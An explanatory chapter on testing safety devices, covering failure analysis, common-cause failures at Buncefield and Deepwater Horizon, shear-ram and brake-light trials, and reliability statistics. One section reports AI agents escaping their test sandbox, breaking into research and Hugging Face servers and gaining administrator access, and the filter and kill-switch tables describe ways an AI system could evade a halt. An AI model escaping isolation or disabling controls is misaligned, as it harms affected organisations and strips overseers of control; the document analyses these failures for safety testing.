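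A failure table that covered only fuel melting would have missed this. The analyst also has to ask what each part of an add-on could do to the rest of the system during normal operation. The plates sat in flowing coolant, so someone had to ask whether their fastenings would hold and where a loose plate would go. A long test at full coolant flow might have revealed a weak fastening, though a short one might not.

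Safety equipment can also cause harm even when it works as designed. At Buncefield, someone noticed the vapour and pressed the fire alarm button, which started the firefighting water pump. The COMAH Competent Authority thinks a spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud. Analysts could have found this danger by asking which equipment would start up inside a cloud of petrol vapour, but only if they had imagined a cloud about 360 metres across.

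### Common-cause failure

A common-cause failure occurs when one cause disables several protections that people had counted as separate. When the gauge on Tank 912 stuck, for example, the depot lost all three alarms.

Poor maintenance and poor records weakened both the gauge and the high-level switch, even though the switch had its own sensor and would have looked independent to an engineer reading a drawing. Motherwell had installed the switch and also maintained the gauge, which had stuck 14 times in a little over three months. Supervisors sometimes freed the gauge by raising it and letting it settle again, and they did not always record the fault. Motherwell never found out why it kept sticking.

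The COMAH Competent Authority adds that the unreliable gauge and the disabled switch made each other more dangerous, because a fault in either device left the depot depending more on the other. The depot had tolerated missing protection before, when it operated Tank 911, one of its busiest petrol tanks, for at least nine months without a high-level switch.

Fitting two copies of the same device gives little protection against a design mistake, because both copies contain it. Two different devices can also fail together if the same people neglect them. On the Deepwater Horizon, the blowout preventer's two control pods had different wiring faults, but both went unnoticed because nobody tested the emergency system properly.

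An analyst can look for common causes of failure by listing everything each protection needs, such as a power supply, a sensor, software, a maintenance crew and a test procedure. Anything that two protections share could disable both. Testers can switch off shared equipment and count how many protections still work. If the protections share a maintenance crew or a test procedure, a different team can check the devices by a different method.

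### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. The models were working as agents that carried out tasks with software tools. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents escaped from their isolated test environment, reached the internet, and broke into OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

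OpenAI wanted to measure what the models could do, so it ran the tests with fewer safeguards than its public products have. The test environment had no safety classifiers or automatic review of the agents' actions, and OpenAI's programs for monitoring a model's written reasoning were not running. The main protection was the agents' isolation. OpenAI had tested and validated it, but the agents found flaws in it that nobody had known about.

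The missing safeguards might have made a large difference. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the protections in the company's public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that the standard ChatGPT software and instructions could make the models more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure. OpenAI also says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI improved its monitoring of such behaviour using what it learned from the incident.

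OpenAI had earlier signs that the isolation did not hold. In late May, a team there noticed an agent using the internet without permission. In early July, after agents had caused an outage, the security team repaired the affected system. The leaders of that response did not know how far the problem went, and the tests resumed. The agents were online again by 8 July and running code on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July. OpenAI did not investigate until 19 July, after a security alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings.

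Outsiders have checked only part of this account. At OpenAI's request, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research examined the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their 91-page analysis focuses on how the agents worked together. The period they studied excludes the warning in May and the alert on 19 July.

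Two tests could have helped. Before starting the agents, staff could have performed a harmless action that should raise an alert and checked whether anyone received it. They would have discovered that no monitor was running. They could also have rehearsed an escape by assuming the isolation had failed and checking what else would detect and stop the agents. A rehearsal does not require finding the unknown flaw first.

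### What can fail in an output filter

An analyst can make a similar table for an AI add-on by going through its three steps (detecting, deciding and acting) and then everything those steps depend on.

| Failure | Effect | How it shows | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter misses harmful content | The user gets a harmful answer | Often not at all, because a user who wanted the answer won't complain | Have a red team try to get harmful answers past the filter |
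| One access route has no filter | Every harmful answer gets through on that route | Not in tests of the other routes | Send a harmless test phrase that the filter should block through every route |
| The filter blocks harmless requests | Honest users lose help, and staff may loosen the filter | Complaints and a rise in blocked requests | Run a large sample of ordinary requests |
| The filter crashes and the system sends answers unchecked | The model has no output protection | Only if someone monitors the filter itself | Switch the filter off in a test copy and see whether answers stop |
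| Staff leave the filter in a trial mode that flags but does not block | Harmful answers reach users | The records show detections, so the filter seems to work | Check what the user receives, not only what the filter records |
| The filter acts after the user has started reading | Part of the harmful answer gets out | The records show a successful block | Record what appears on the user's screen and when |

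A missing filter on one route to a model is easy to overlook because the filter works properly wherever it is installed. A company may offer the same model through a website, a phone app and a connection for other companies' software, and its own staff may use another route. If testers use only the website, their results apply only there. In the Hugging Face incident, safeguards that protected OpenAI's public products were absent from an internal test. The company therefore needs a complete list of routes before testing, and needs to update it whenever staff add a route.

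If staff loosen the filter to reduce false activations, the red team has to retest it at the new threshold. If they switch it off for an important customer, the table needs a new row for that customer's route.

### What can fail in a kill switch

For a kill switch, the analyst has to trace the stop command from the person or program that issues it through to everything the AI system has started.

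| Failure | Effect | How it shows | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The switch stops one process, but tasks it delegated to others run on | The system continues to act | The control screen may report a successful stop | Have the system delegate harmless tasks, halt it, and look for activity everywhere it had access |
| The halt order depends on a network or account that the AI system has disabled | Nothing stops | Often only in an emergency | Cut off the network or account in a test copy and try to halt the system |
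| Nobody with authority to order the halt is available or willing | The halt comes too late | A long delay between alert and action | Hold an unannounced drill and time it |
| Stopping leaves a task half finished | Data or equipment may be in an unsafe state | Often only when someone tries to use them | Halt a test copy at different points and inspect the result |
| An intruder uses or disables the switch | A needed service stops, or a dangerous one can't be halted | An unexplained halt, or no sign until someone needs the switch | Have a red team try both on a test copy |

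Stopping an AI agent may not stop programs it has left running on machines outside the company's control. When OpenAI began stopping its test runs on 19 July, its agents had already run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. A test of the kill switch therefore has to include machines and accounts that the switch doesn't control directly. If something keeps running there, the company needs another way to stop it, such as cancelling the passwords it uses or calling the machine's owner.

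People may also hesitate to stop expensive work over an alert that could be false. Since the incident, OpenAI has expected staff who receive one of its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule clarifies what to do when nobody is sure, but agents that can do serious damage in ten minutes would need a faster response.

An intruder could use a kill switch to shut down a service that people depend on, such as a hospital's record system. The intruder could also be the AI system itself. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters, and an agent with such access might be able to disable a kill switch running on the same machines. Keeping the switch on separate machines with separate passwords makes this harder. Requiring two people to approve a halt protects against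 misuse but takes time, so a timed drill has to include the approvals.

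## Testing the device against the real hazard

A protective device could pass every test in its failure table and still not prevent the harm, because each test covers only one fault. Testers therefore start with single parts and work up to the whole device in use. Early tests are cheap and reveal mistakes while they are still easy to correct, though the more expensive later tests come closer to reproducing the real hazard.

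### Four kinds of test

A component test checks one part on its own. For the petrol tank's trip, staff might time the valve on a bench or check that the controller's program responds to the right level. Goteti notes that companies usually test the logic solver at the factory, which leaves time to fix errors before the full test on site. A component test can find a 24-volt output module in a slot meant for a 120-volt one, for example, but it can't show that the parts work together.

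In a type test, the maker exposes a sample of the device to the hazard, or something close to it, and applies the result to other devices of the same design. The American Petroleum Institute's standard for blowout preventers includes a type test in which the maker hangs a length of drill pipe in the preventer, closes the shear ram on it, and checks that the ram cuts the pipe and seals the opening in a single operation. Passing shows that the design can cut and seal, but not that a particular preventer is wired correctly.

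An end-to-end test covers the installed device from sensor to final action. Goteti advises creating the alarm condition at the sensing device if possible, instead of sending an electronic signal from the transmitter. For the trip, this means raising the float and timing the valve. If the controller acts only when two of three sensors agree, testers also have to check what it does when one sensor fails or is bypassed.

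Many plants can't stop for a full test every time a part is due for testing. Control Global's *How to develop SIF proof tests*, a guide to testing industrial safety functions, allows the parts to be tested separately as long as the tests overlap. Without overlap, one team might test the sensor but not its cable while another starts at the controller, leaving the cable untested. The guide still recommends an end-to-end test at the beginning and during major shutdowns.

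A controlled field trial compares people or sites that have the device with similar ones that don't, and counts the harm in each group. It is the only one of these tests that measures how much harm the device prevents in ordinary use. But it needs enough harmful events to compare the groups, so it suits car crashes better than a tank overfill that reaches the trip once a century.

### Can the ram cut this pipe?

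In 2002, the US offshore regulator, then called the Minerals Management Service, wanted to know whether drilling rigs could cut the pipe they were using. WEST Engineering Services' *Mini Shear Study* (2002) covered 14 rigs that the firm had worked with during a recent round of upgrades. Seven had not tested their shear rams on pipe. The other seven had, and six of them had recorded the hydraulic pressure the ram needed to cut it.

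The study took 3,000 pounds per square inch (psi) as the pressure available on the rig. A ram needs more pressure at sea than in a workshop, because the heavy drilling mud in the well pushes it open. WEST Engineering Services therefore added a correction for the greatest water depth at which each rig could work.

| Rig | Pipe (diameter and weight per foot) | Pressure needed in the workshop (psi) | Pressure needed at full depth (psi) | Enough pressure at full depth? |
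|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.5 in, 24.7 lb, new | 2,800 | 3,104 | No |
| B | 5.5 in, 21.9 lb | 2,250 | 2,751 | Yes |
| C | 5 in, 24.7 lb, used | 2,360 | 2,499 | Yes |
| C | 5 in, 24.7 lb, new | 3,930 | 4,069 | No |
| D | 5 in, 19.5 lb | 2,500 | 2,715 | Yes |
| D | 5.5 in, 24.7 lb (two results) | 3,700 and 3,900 | 3,915 and 4,115 | No |
| E | 5.5 in, 25.9 lb | 2,400 | 2,824 | Yes |
| F | 6.625 in, 27.7 lb | 2,800 | 2,859 | Yes |
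| G | 5 in, 19.5 lb, weaker steel | Under 3,000 | Not known | Not known |

Five of the seven rigs passed in the workshop. Rigs C and D failed because each needed more than 3,000 psi for its tougher pipe. At full depth, rig A failed too. Rig G dropped out because the firm's files listed only "under 3,000" rather than a measured pressure, which left three passes out of six. Even that result was optimistic, because the correction covered mud and seawater but not the extra pressure when oil or gas forces its way up the well, which is when a crew needs the ram.

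Rig C's two pipes had the same diameter, weight and grade of steel, yet the new one took 1,570 psi more to cut. Newer steel is more ductile, so it squashes where older pipe would crack. The two look the same, and at least one rig had mixed pipe from different sources without keeping adequate records. On such a rig, a delivery of new pipe could invalidate an old test result even if the ram hadn't changed.

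The industry standard did not solve this problem. For large preventers, it specified a test on 5-inch pipe weighing 19.5 pounds per foot, the same kind that rig G had cut, with no pressure in the well and no tension in the pipe. Some deepwater rigs were using pipe more than twice as heavy. The standard's suggested procedure also allowed testers to guide the lower part of the pipe to keep it from bending too much, whereas the pipe in the Deepwater Horizon's preventer had buckled.

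These 14 rigs were not a random sample, so nobody can use them to estimate how many rigs worldwide would have failed. WEST Engineering Services' *Shear Ram Capabilities Study* (2004), a second report for the regulator, restated the result by saying that only three of the 14 rigs were found able to cut their pipe at full depth. Three is the correct count of rigs with evidence that they could, but the seven untested rigs might also have passed, and their owners didn't know whether they would.

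For the 2004 study, the firm did no new tests on rigs. It collected the manufacturers' records of 214 cuts and compared them with a formula that the industry used to predict the force needed:

force = 0.577 × yield strength of the steel × cross-sectional area of the pipe wall

In 49 cuts the pipe took more force than the formula predicted. Another 18 couldn't be compared because the manufacturers hadn't supplied the yield strength, the stress at which the steel begins to deform permanently. The formula did worst on the weakest of the three grades of steel, where its prediction was too low for 26 of 33 cuts. WEST Engineering Services then fitted a new formula that included how far the steel stretches before breaking, and added a safety margin. For the strongest and most common grade, the force this predicted was enough for 129 of 135 cuts. The new formula is a better guide, but the firm had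 fitted it to the same cuts, and still recommended a real test wherever the calculation left doubt.

The formulas also applied only to plain pipe. Lengths of drill pipe screw together at thick joints, and a ram that closes on a joint will almost certainly fail and damage its blades. The only field failure the firm could find was the 1979 Ixtoc 1 blowout off Mexico, when the rams closed on drill collars, which are heavy, thick-walled pipes. The Anchorage Daily News (2010) reported that drillers had known about several of these weaknesses for years before the Deepwater Horizon accident.

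Some later tests have used the items that rigs put through their preventers. Schlumberger's *Off-Center Tool Joint Shear Ram Compliant with Upcoming Stringent Requirements* (2020) describes customers asking the manufacturer to test a new ram on cables they regularly used. According to the company, the ram cut the cables, and casing up to 16 inches wide, in front of an independent witness.

### When the real hazard is too dangerous to create

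A workshop can test a ram on real pipe, but nobody will let a well blow out to test one. A depot can't safely keep pumping petrol into a tank to see if the trip will stop it, because if the trip has failed, the test causes the accident. Testers have to use safer substitutes, all of which leave out part of the real event.

In the simplest substitute test, a technician sends the controller the signal that a full tank would produce and checks that the valve closes. This tests the controller and the valve but not the float. Lifting the float by hand also tests its movement, but not whether petrol would lift it. Filling the tank with water is closer to the real hazard, but water is denser than petrol and pushes the float up harder, so a heavy or sticky float might work in water and fail in petrol.

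If fully closing a valve would stop the plant, staff may test it by moving it only 10 to 20% of the way. According to Control Global, this shows that the valve isn't stuck. It doesn't show how long the valve takes to close fully or whether it leaks when closed. If this partial test can detect 75% of dangerous faults, repeating it more often won't find the other 25%.

Even a full-closure test is usually an easy one, because most plants run it during a shutdown, when there is no pressure difference across the valve. In warm weather, the valve may also move with less friction than in winter.

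Engineers can scale down explosions. One kilogram of explosive at two metres produces about the same peak pressure as a tonne at 20 metres, but the pressure lasts only a tenth as long. A full-size blast wall might survive the small explosion and collapse in the large one, so engineers would test a one-tenth scale model of the wall instead. Clouds of petrol vapour are harder to scale because the flame speeds up as it passes pipes and other obstacles, and a small cloud may only burn where a large one would explode.

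### How to argue that a substitute is fair

To justify using a substitute for the real hazard, the tester lists how the two differ and works out whether each difference makes the test easier or harder. A pass still counts if the test is harder than reality, but if it is easier, the tester needs a correction and some reason to believe it is large enough.

In its 2004 shear-ram study, WEST Engineering Services recommended testing the ram on the pipe that the rig would use, with the hydraulic pressure reduced to allow for depth and well pressure. In one example, a preventer sits under 6,000 feet of water, and the mud adds 105 psi to the pressure the ram needs. Oil or gas is also pushing up at 2,000 psi. The hydraulic piston has a mechanical advantage of 10.49 over the well pressure, so overcoming it takes 2,000 ÷ 10.49, or about 190 psi more. The two additions total 295 psi, so if the rig can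 supply 3,000 psi, the ram should cut the pipe in the workshop at 2,705 psi.

This is a good argument because anyone can check the physics and the test uses the real pipe. But it covers only differences in pressure, not a pipe lying off-centre, as one did on the Deepwater Horizon.

Control Global describes how plants compensate for testing valves without pressure. They fit an actuator stronger than the calculation requires, then compare each closure with a record made when the valve was new. If the valve closes more slowly, friction is probably increasing and using up the spare force. Staff should also measure the air supply, because in many valves air compresses the spring that later closes the valve, and low air pressure leaves the spring with less force. These checks help show that the valve hasn't got worse, but plants still need the original calculation or a test under pressure to show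 that it was strong enough to begin with.

People's reactions can also make a test easier than real use. A device that depends on someone noticing a signal may work very well while the signal is new, but less well once people are used to it, as happened with a brake light.

### The raised brake light

Since the 1986 model year, new cars in the United States have had a third brake light, mounted in the centre and higher than the other two. It is meant to help the driver behind notice braking sooner. In experiments, it shortened reaction times by 0.11 seconds, in which a car going 60 miles an hour travels about three metres.

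Before requiring the light, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, tested it on working vehicles. The first trial began in 1975 with 2,100 taxis in the Washington area, according to the Transportation Research Board, and compared several arrangements of lights. Taxis with the raised light had 54% fewer rear-end crashes in which the car in front had been braking. *Validation of the Reduction of Rear-End Collisions by a High-Mounted Auxiliary Stoplamp* (1981) reports a larger trial with 5,400 telephone company cars, half with the light and half without. They covered 55 million miles in 12 months, and the reduction was 53%. A third trial, with New York taxis, gave a similar result.

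These were good trials by most standards, with control groups, real traffic and a repeat by different drivers in different places. But the light's effect on the roads was far smaller. Kahane and Hertz (1998), in *The Long-Term Effectiveness of Center High Mounted Stop Lamps in Passenger Cars*, used police records from eight states and found that the light prevented 4.3% of rear-end crashes from 1989 to 1995 (margin of error 2.9 to 5.8%).

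The usual comparison of 50% with 4% exaggerates the gap, because the trial figures count only crashes in which the front car was braking. Those are about two-thirds of rear-end crashes, so the trial result amounts to a reduction of about 35% in all rear-end crashes. The fair comparison is 35% with 4.3%, which is still about an eightfold difference.

Kahane and Hertz had no control group, since nearly every new car got the light in the same year. They compared 1986 cars with older ones, using other kinds of crash to estimate how much each group was on the road. In Florida in 1987, for instance, the 1985 cars had 6,773 rear impacts and 22,959 other crashes. The 1986 cars had 25,989 other crashes, so at the same ratio they would have had 7,667 rear impacts. They actually had 7,161, or 7% fewer.

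That method can mislead because rear impacts make up a smaller share of cars' crashes as the cars get older, perhaps because younger and more aggressive drivers buy them. Compared with 1980 cars, the 1986 cars appeared to have 20% more rear impacts, with or without the light. Kahane and Hertz corrected for age and for the roughly 10% of older cars whose owners had added a raised light. Their result might be off by a point or two, but other evidence makes a large error unlikely. *Effectiveness estimates for center high-mounted stop lamps* (Farmer, 1996) found a 5% reduction using insurance claims, and *The Effect of Center High Mounted Stop Lamp (CHMSL) on Rear-End Accidents* (Bar-Gera and Schechtman, 2005) reached a similar estimate in Israel.

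### Why the trials were so far out

The leading explanation is that drivers rarely saw a raised brake light during the trials and may have paid it special attention, then got used to it once millions of cars had one. The later figures partly fit this. The reduction was 8.5% in 1987 and 7.2% in 1988, then levelled off at 4.3%. The effect also seems to have faded most in pile-ups of three or more vehicles, where a driver might notice the light two cars ahead. In 1987 the light worked better in these than in two-car crashes, but by 1989 to 1995 it worked less than half as well.

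Novelty can't easily explain the 1986 result, though. The lights were newest then, yet Kahane and Hertz found a reduction of only 5.1%. And the fall from 8.5% to 4.3% is small compared with the earlier fall from 35%. Nobody measured whether drivers had got used to the light before the official figures began, but it is plausible, since suppliers had made or imported about four million add-on kits by mid-1986.

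Differences in reporting may also have mattered. In the trials, participants reported their own crashes, including whether they had been braking, while the later studies used police or insurance records. If the light mainly prevented small bumps the police never hear about, police records would understate its effect. But the light worked about equally well in crashes with and without injuries, and Kahane and Hertz doubted that differences in the data could explain much of the decline.

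Taxis work mostly in cities, and in the later data the light was less effective near traffic signals, where it prevented 1.8% of rear-end crashes compared with 6.1% elsewhere. On that evidence, a taxi trial should have underestimated the benefit, so the unusual way taxis are used doesn't explain the trial's result either.

*The High Mounted Brake Lamp* (1999) attributes the light's small effect to weak research behind the design, including a lack of evidence for the high position and no valid theory of how drivers behave. That might explain why the light does little now, but not why three trials found a large effect. Novelty is still the best single explanation for the difference, though how much of it novelty explains is unknown.

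The light was still worth having. Kahane and Hertz estimated that it would save $655 million a year in property damage once all cars and light trucks had it, at a cost of $206 million. It had little or no effect on fatal crashes.

A better trial would have run for several years and reported each year separately, because a 12-month average can hide a decline. It would also have fitted the light to most cars in some towns and none in others. The drivers behind have to get used to the light, and a trial with a few thousand equipped cars scattered across the country could not test how those drivers react when they see it all day. The researchers could also have checked the drivers' own reports against police and insurance records, and measured reaction times again after a year or two to see whether the 0.11-second difference had lasted.

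Testing the light would have been easier before it became compulsory. NHTSA later tried to find out whether brake lights with LEDs prevent more crashes, but every car model in its comparison had also changed its rear lighting layout or its whole design when it switched to LEDs. The agency concluded that it probably couldn't get a firm answer from the crash data.

### A checklist for a valid test

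1. Compare the result with what happens without the device. This is easy for a shear ram, because an uncut pipe stays in one piece. Most cars don't get hit from behind in a given year anyway, so a brake light needs a control group.
2. Make the demands realistic. Use the pipe that is on the rig, the tank's full filling rate, and people who have had time to get used to the device. Where a substitute is easier than the real hazard, correct for it or state the gap.
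3. Test the full chain, from the first sign of danger to the final result. For a ram, the final result is a sealed well, so WEST Engineering Services counted a test as successful only if the ram both cut the pipe and sealed.
4. Count the harm that the device causes, including harm from false activations. A trip that closes a valve too fast can send a damaging pressure surge back up the pipe. Kahane and Hertz assumed that the brake light didn't affect other kinds of crash. If it had caused some, their method would have made the light look better.
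5. Fix the pass criteria before the test, and record measurements as well as passes. One manufacturer's procedure allowed the pressure under a closed ram to fall by less than 100 psi in ten minutes, starting from 15,000 psi. A rig operator's procedure called for a similar pressure test but set no limit for leaks, so the people running it could decide afterwards how much leakage was acceptable.

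## How many tests are enough

One successful test shows that a device can work, but not how often it will fail. The layer of protection analysis set a limit of one failure in 200 demands for the depot's trip. A trip that failed one time in 20, ten times the limit, would still pass a single test 95% of the time.

### When every test succeeds

Call the trip's true PFD p. The trip handles one demand with probability 1 − p, and if the tests are independent, it handles n in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who has seen n successes and no failures wants to know how large p could be before such a run becomes too unlikely to believe. Testers often draw the line at a 5% chance:

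(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The p that solves this equation is the 95% upper bound on the PFD. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so the bound is about 3/n. *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2020) gives the general bound as 1 − α^(1/n), where α is the chance of error, here 5%.

| PFD to demonstrate | Tests at 95% confidence, no failures | Tests at 95% confidence, one failure | Tests at 99% confidence, no failures |
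|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 46 | 44 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 473 | 459 |
| 0.005 (the tank's trip) | 598 | 947 | 919 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,742 | 4,603 |

A trip with a PFD of exactly 0.005 would pass all 598 tests only about one time in 20, and a worse one would pass them less often. This doesn't mean that a trip that passes all 598 has a 95% chance of being good enough.

Even a trip with a PFD of 0.001, five times better than the depot needs, has a 45% chance of failing at least once in 598 tests and so not passing. A company that wants to be fairly sure of passing needs either a device with a PFD well below the limit or a longer test that allows some failures.

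If the depot allows one failure, it needs about 950 tests, and if it allows two, about 1,260. It has to choose how many failures to allow before testing starts. If the tester plans 598 tests but extends them to 947 after seeing one failure, a trip whose failure rate is right at the limit can pass with either no failures in 598 tests or one in 947. This raises its chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%.

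### Faults that develop while the trip waits

Staff could lift the trip's float 598 times in a week, but they would learn little about whether it tends to seize. The first lift would free a sticky float, and the other 597 would move a float that had just moved. The tests could show that the trip worked that week, but a real demand comes after the float has been still for months, when it may have seized.

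For faults that develop over time, engineers start from the rate at which dangerous faults appear. As in Kletz's estimates from 1971, a fault stays hidden for half a test interval on average. The average PFD is the fraction of time for which the trip is dead:

average PFD ≈ dangerous failure rate × test interval ÷ 2

The formula is accurate when faults are equally likely to appear at any time, faults are rare compared with tests, and staff repair the trip as soon as they find a fault.

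Suppose the whole trip, from float to valve, develops 0.000001 dangerous faults an hour, or about one every 114 years. A year has 8,760 hours, so with yearly tests the average PFD is 0.000001 × 8,760 ÷ 2, or 0.0044, which is within the limit of 0.005. If the depot tests the trip only every two years, the average PFD doubles to 0.0088, which exceeds the limit.

The failure rate itself needs evidence. By the same reasoning as for the 598 tests, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 0.000001 an hour takes about three million hours of service without a dangerous fault. One trip would take 342 years to accumulate those hours. A company with 100 similar trips could do it in about three and a half years, if its sites maintain the trips equally well and its tests would have found any dangerous faults.

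Testing more often shortens the time a fault stays hidden, but the test itself may disable the trip. Weekly two-hour tests while the tank is in use would disable it for 104 hours a year, or 1.2% of the time, which is more than twice what the depot can tolerate. According to Control Global, IEC 61511 requires other measures to keep the plant safe during such a test. At the depot, someone might watch the level with a hand on the valve.

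### Faults that the test cannot find

The formula assumes that each test finds every dangerous fault. Engineers call the share of dangerous faults that a test finds its proof test coverage. Valve Magazine's *Are Your Safety Instrumented Systems Proof Tests Effective?* gives a typical range of 40 to 90%, and about 70% for a test that only confirms a valve moves through its full travel. Such a test can miss a damaged seat that lets the closed valve leak.

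If the yearly test of the trip finds 90% of dangerous faults, and the other 10% wait for an overhaul every ten years, the calculation becomes:

(0.9 × 0.00438) + (0.1 × 0.0438) ≈ 0.0083

The trip no longer meets the PFD limit. The few faults that the test misses add more to the PFD than all those it finds, because they remain undetected ten times as long. Testing twice a year would lower the PFD only to 0.0064. An overhaul every two years, with the yearly test unchanged, would lower it to 0.0048, just inside the limit. With 70% coverage and a ten-year overhaul, the PFD would be 0.016, which is only SIL 1.

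In a Valve Magazine example of a similar high-level trip over 25 years, assuming perfect tests overstated the risk reduction by a factor of 8.5. The more realistic calculation also allowed for imperfect maintenance and time out of service during tests, so faults that the tests miss may not account for the whole difference.

A low coverage figure doesn't necessarily mean a worse device. In another of the magazine's examples, two products each have 100 dangerous faults per billion hours. The first product's automatic checks find 10 of them, and a manual test finds 72 of the remaining 90, so the test's coverage is 80%. The second product's automatic checks find 90, and the manual test finds two of the remaining 10, a coverage of 20%. Yet the second product has only eight undetected faults, compared with 18 in the first.

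### Adding a second trip

A depot that can't meet its target with one trip might fit a second of the same design, with its own float, controller and valve. The tank would then overflow only if both were dead. If staff test both trips on the same day, the chance that both are dead, averaged over the year, is about 0.00003. To get this figure, the failure rate is multiplied by the test interval, and the result is squared and divided by three. It is slightly higher than the 0.00002 or so from multiplying 0.0044 by itself, because both trips are most likely to be dead at the same time, just before the next test.

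That figure assumes the faults are independent. Suppose 10% of dangerous faults affect both trips, perhaps because the floats came from the same bad batch or a technician wired both controllers wrongly. These shared faults add 0.1 × 0.0044, or 0.00044. With the separate faults, the total is about 0.0005, roughly 18 times the independent figure.

A third identical trip would hardly help if the shared faults disabled it too. Testing the two trips six months apart would help more. A shared fault would then go undetected for three months on average instead of six, as long as staff who find it in one trip also check the other.

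Nearly all of the 0.0005 depends on the assumed 10%. The depot can't measure that share from its own two trips, because they will probably never fail together while anyone is recording failures. It has to estimate the share from what the trips have in common.

### Why very reliable software defeats testing

Software doesn't wear out, so when it fails on a demand, the mistake was already in the program. The failure-rate formula leaves such mistakes out, so testers go back to counting demands. On the depot's trip, hardware faults account for 0.0044 of the 0.005 allowed, which leaves about 0.0006 for mistakes in the design and the controller's program. Showing that these mistakes stay within that limit would take about 5,000 successful tests, which is feasible if staff can simulate the demands quickly.

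Much lower failure rates are impractical to verify by testing, as Butler and Finelli (1993) argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. At NASA, where they worked, flight software might have to fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour missions. Software that just met this target would run for ten billion hours on average before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running in parallel, the first failure would take 114 years on average, and one failure is too few for a good estimate of the failure rate.

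They also considered whether testers could fix each bug as they found it and extrapolate from the improvement. In an earlier experiment, one program's chance of failing on an input was 0.98 after one fix and less than 0.0008 after six. Even on the generous assumption that this trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of running the program. Extrapolation would therefore save far too little time.

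In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) similarly calculated that a program that has run for some time without failing has an even chance of running for as long again, if nothing else is known about it. To have even odds that it will last a billion hours, someone would first have to watch it run for a billion hours without failing.

Fixing bugs improves reliability less and less as testing goes on, because the bugs that cause frequent failures show up first and the ones left cause them less often. In tests of a military-style command and control system, total running time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

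A company's good record with earlier products adds only limited confidence in the next one. On the simplest assumptions, if its method has succeeded on ten projects out of ten, the chance that it succeeds on the next is 11 in 12. Having separate teams write the same program helps somewhat, but their versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Software can still be very reliable, and Littlewood and Strigini pointed to telephone switches that had achieved very high reliability in use. They objected to claiming such reliability before the software had been in service long enough to show it.

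Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that receive few inputs and can be tested much faster than they operate. A flight-control program that takes ten inputs a second would need over a million years of testing at its normal speed. If a system took one input a month and each test lasted a tenth of a second, the same calculation would give 16 days. They thought this exception irrelevant to flight control, but a nuclear shutdown system comes closer to qualifying, because real demands are rare and a simulated one may take only about a minute.

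### The protection software at Sizewell B

Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England, has two emergency shutdown systems for its reactor, a primary one that uses computers and a secondary one that does not. A 1991 government answer to Parliament, published in Hansard as *Sizewell B*, said the regulator would not let the operator use the primary system's software without an acceptable safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the software is safe for its purpose.

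Statistical testing was part of that argument. Tooley and Stokes (1992), in *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system [at Sizewell B]*, describe plans to test a representative set of the equipment with a rig built by Rolls-Royce and Associates. According to Bishop and Povyakalo, testers ran 5,000 simulated demands on the final version to support a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.001 at 99% confidence. Supporting that claim requires 4,603 demands without a failure.

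Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the whole protection system needed a probability of failure on demand of one in ten million. Testing that figure directly at 99% confidence would take about 46 million demands. The secondary system had a target of 0.0001, which combines with the primary system's 0.001 to give one in ten million only if the two fail independently. Using different technology makes independence easier to believe, but it would not help if the designers of both systems had worked from the same incomplete list of possible emergencies.

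Bishop and Povyakalo bound a system's PFD without assuming that its programs fail independently. Suppose three different programs vote on whether to shut down a reactor, so the system fails only if at least two of them do, and each passes 1,500 tests. The 95% bound on each program's PFD is about 0.002. Treating their failures as independent would give a system PFD of about 0.00001. In the worst case, two programs share a single fault and fail on exactly the same demands. The system's bound is then 0.001, half the bound for one program, because tests of either program could have revealed the shared fault.

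### What earlier evidence can add

Bayesian methods take into account what engineers already know about a device, which counting tests from zero ignores. The assessor first gives a probability to each possible PFD, based on evidence such as how the software was written and how similar products have performed, and then updates those probabilities as test results come in.

In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), one assessor starts out 63% sure that the probability of failure on demand is no worse than 0.0001. That belief is equivalent to 10,000 successful tests, so the assessor needs about 20,000 more to become 95% sure, while someone starting from zero needs about 30,000. Running fewer tests is justified if good evidence supports the 63%, but if that figure is a guess, the assessor has assumed a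 third of the required evidence.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, take a more cautious approach. Their assessor gives probabilities to only a few ranges of the probability of failure on demand (PFD), and they calculate the worst result that any belief consistent with those probabilities could produce. They compare this with the common assumption that every PFD from 0 to 1 is equally likely. To justify a 99% chance that software will handle its next 46 demands, the common method requires 4,602 tests without a failure, while the cautious one requires between 39,000 and 47,000.

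Bayesian methods don't always reduce the amount of testing needed, and they don't remove the difficulty Littlewood and Strigini described. An assessor who wants to claim a typical life of a million hours after testing for a thousand has to believe most of the claim beforehand. But the methods make that belief explicit, so a regulator can dispute it.

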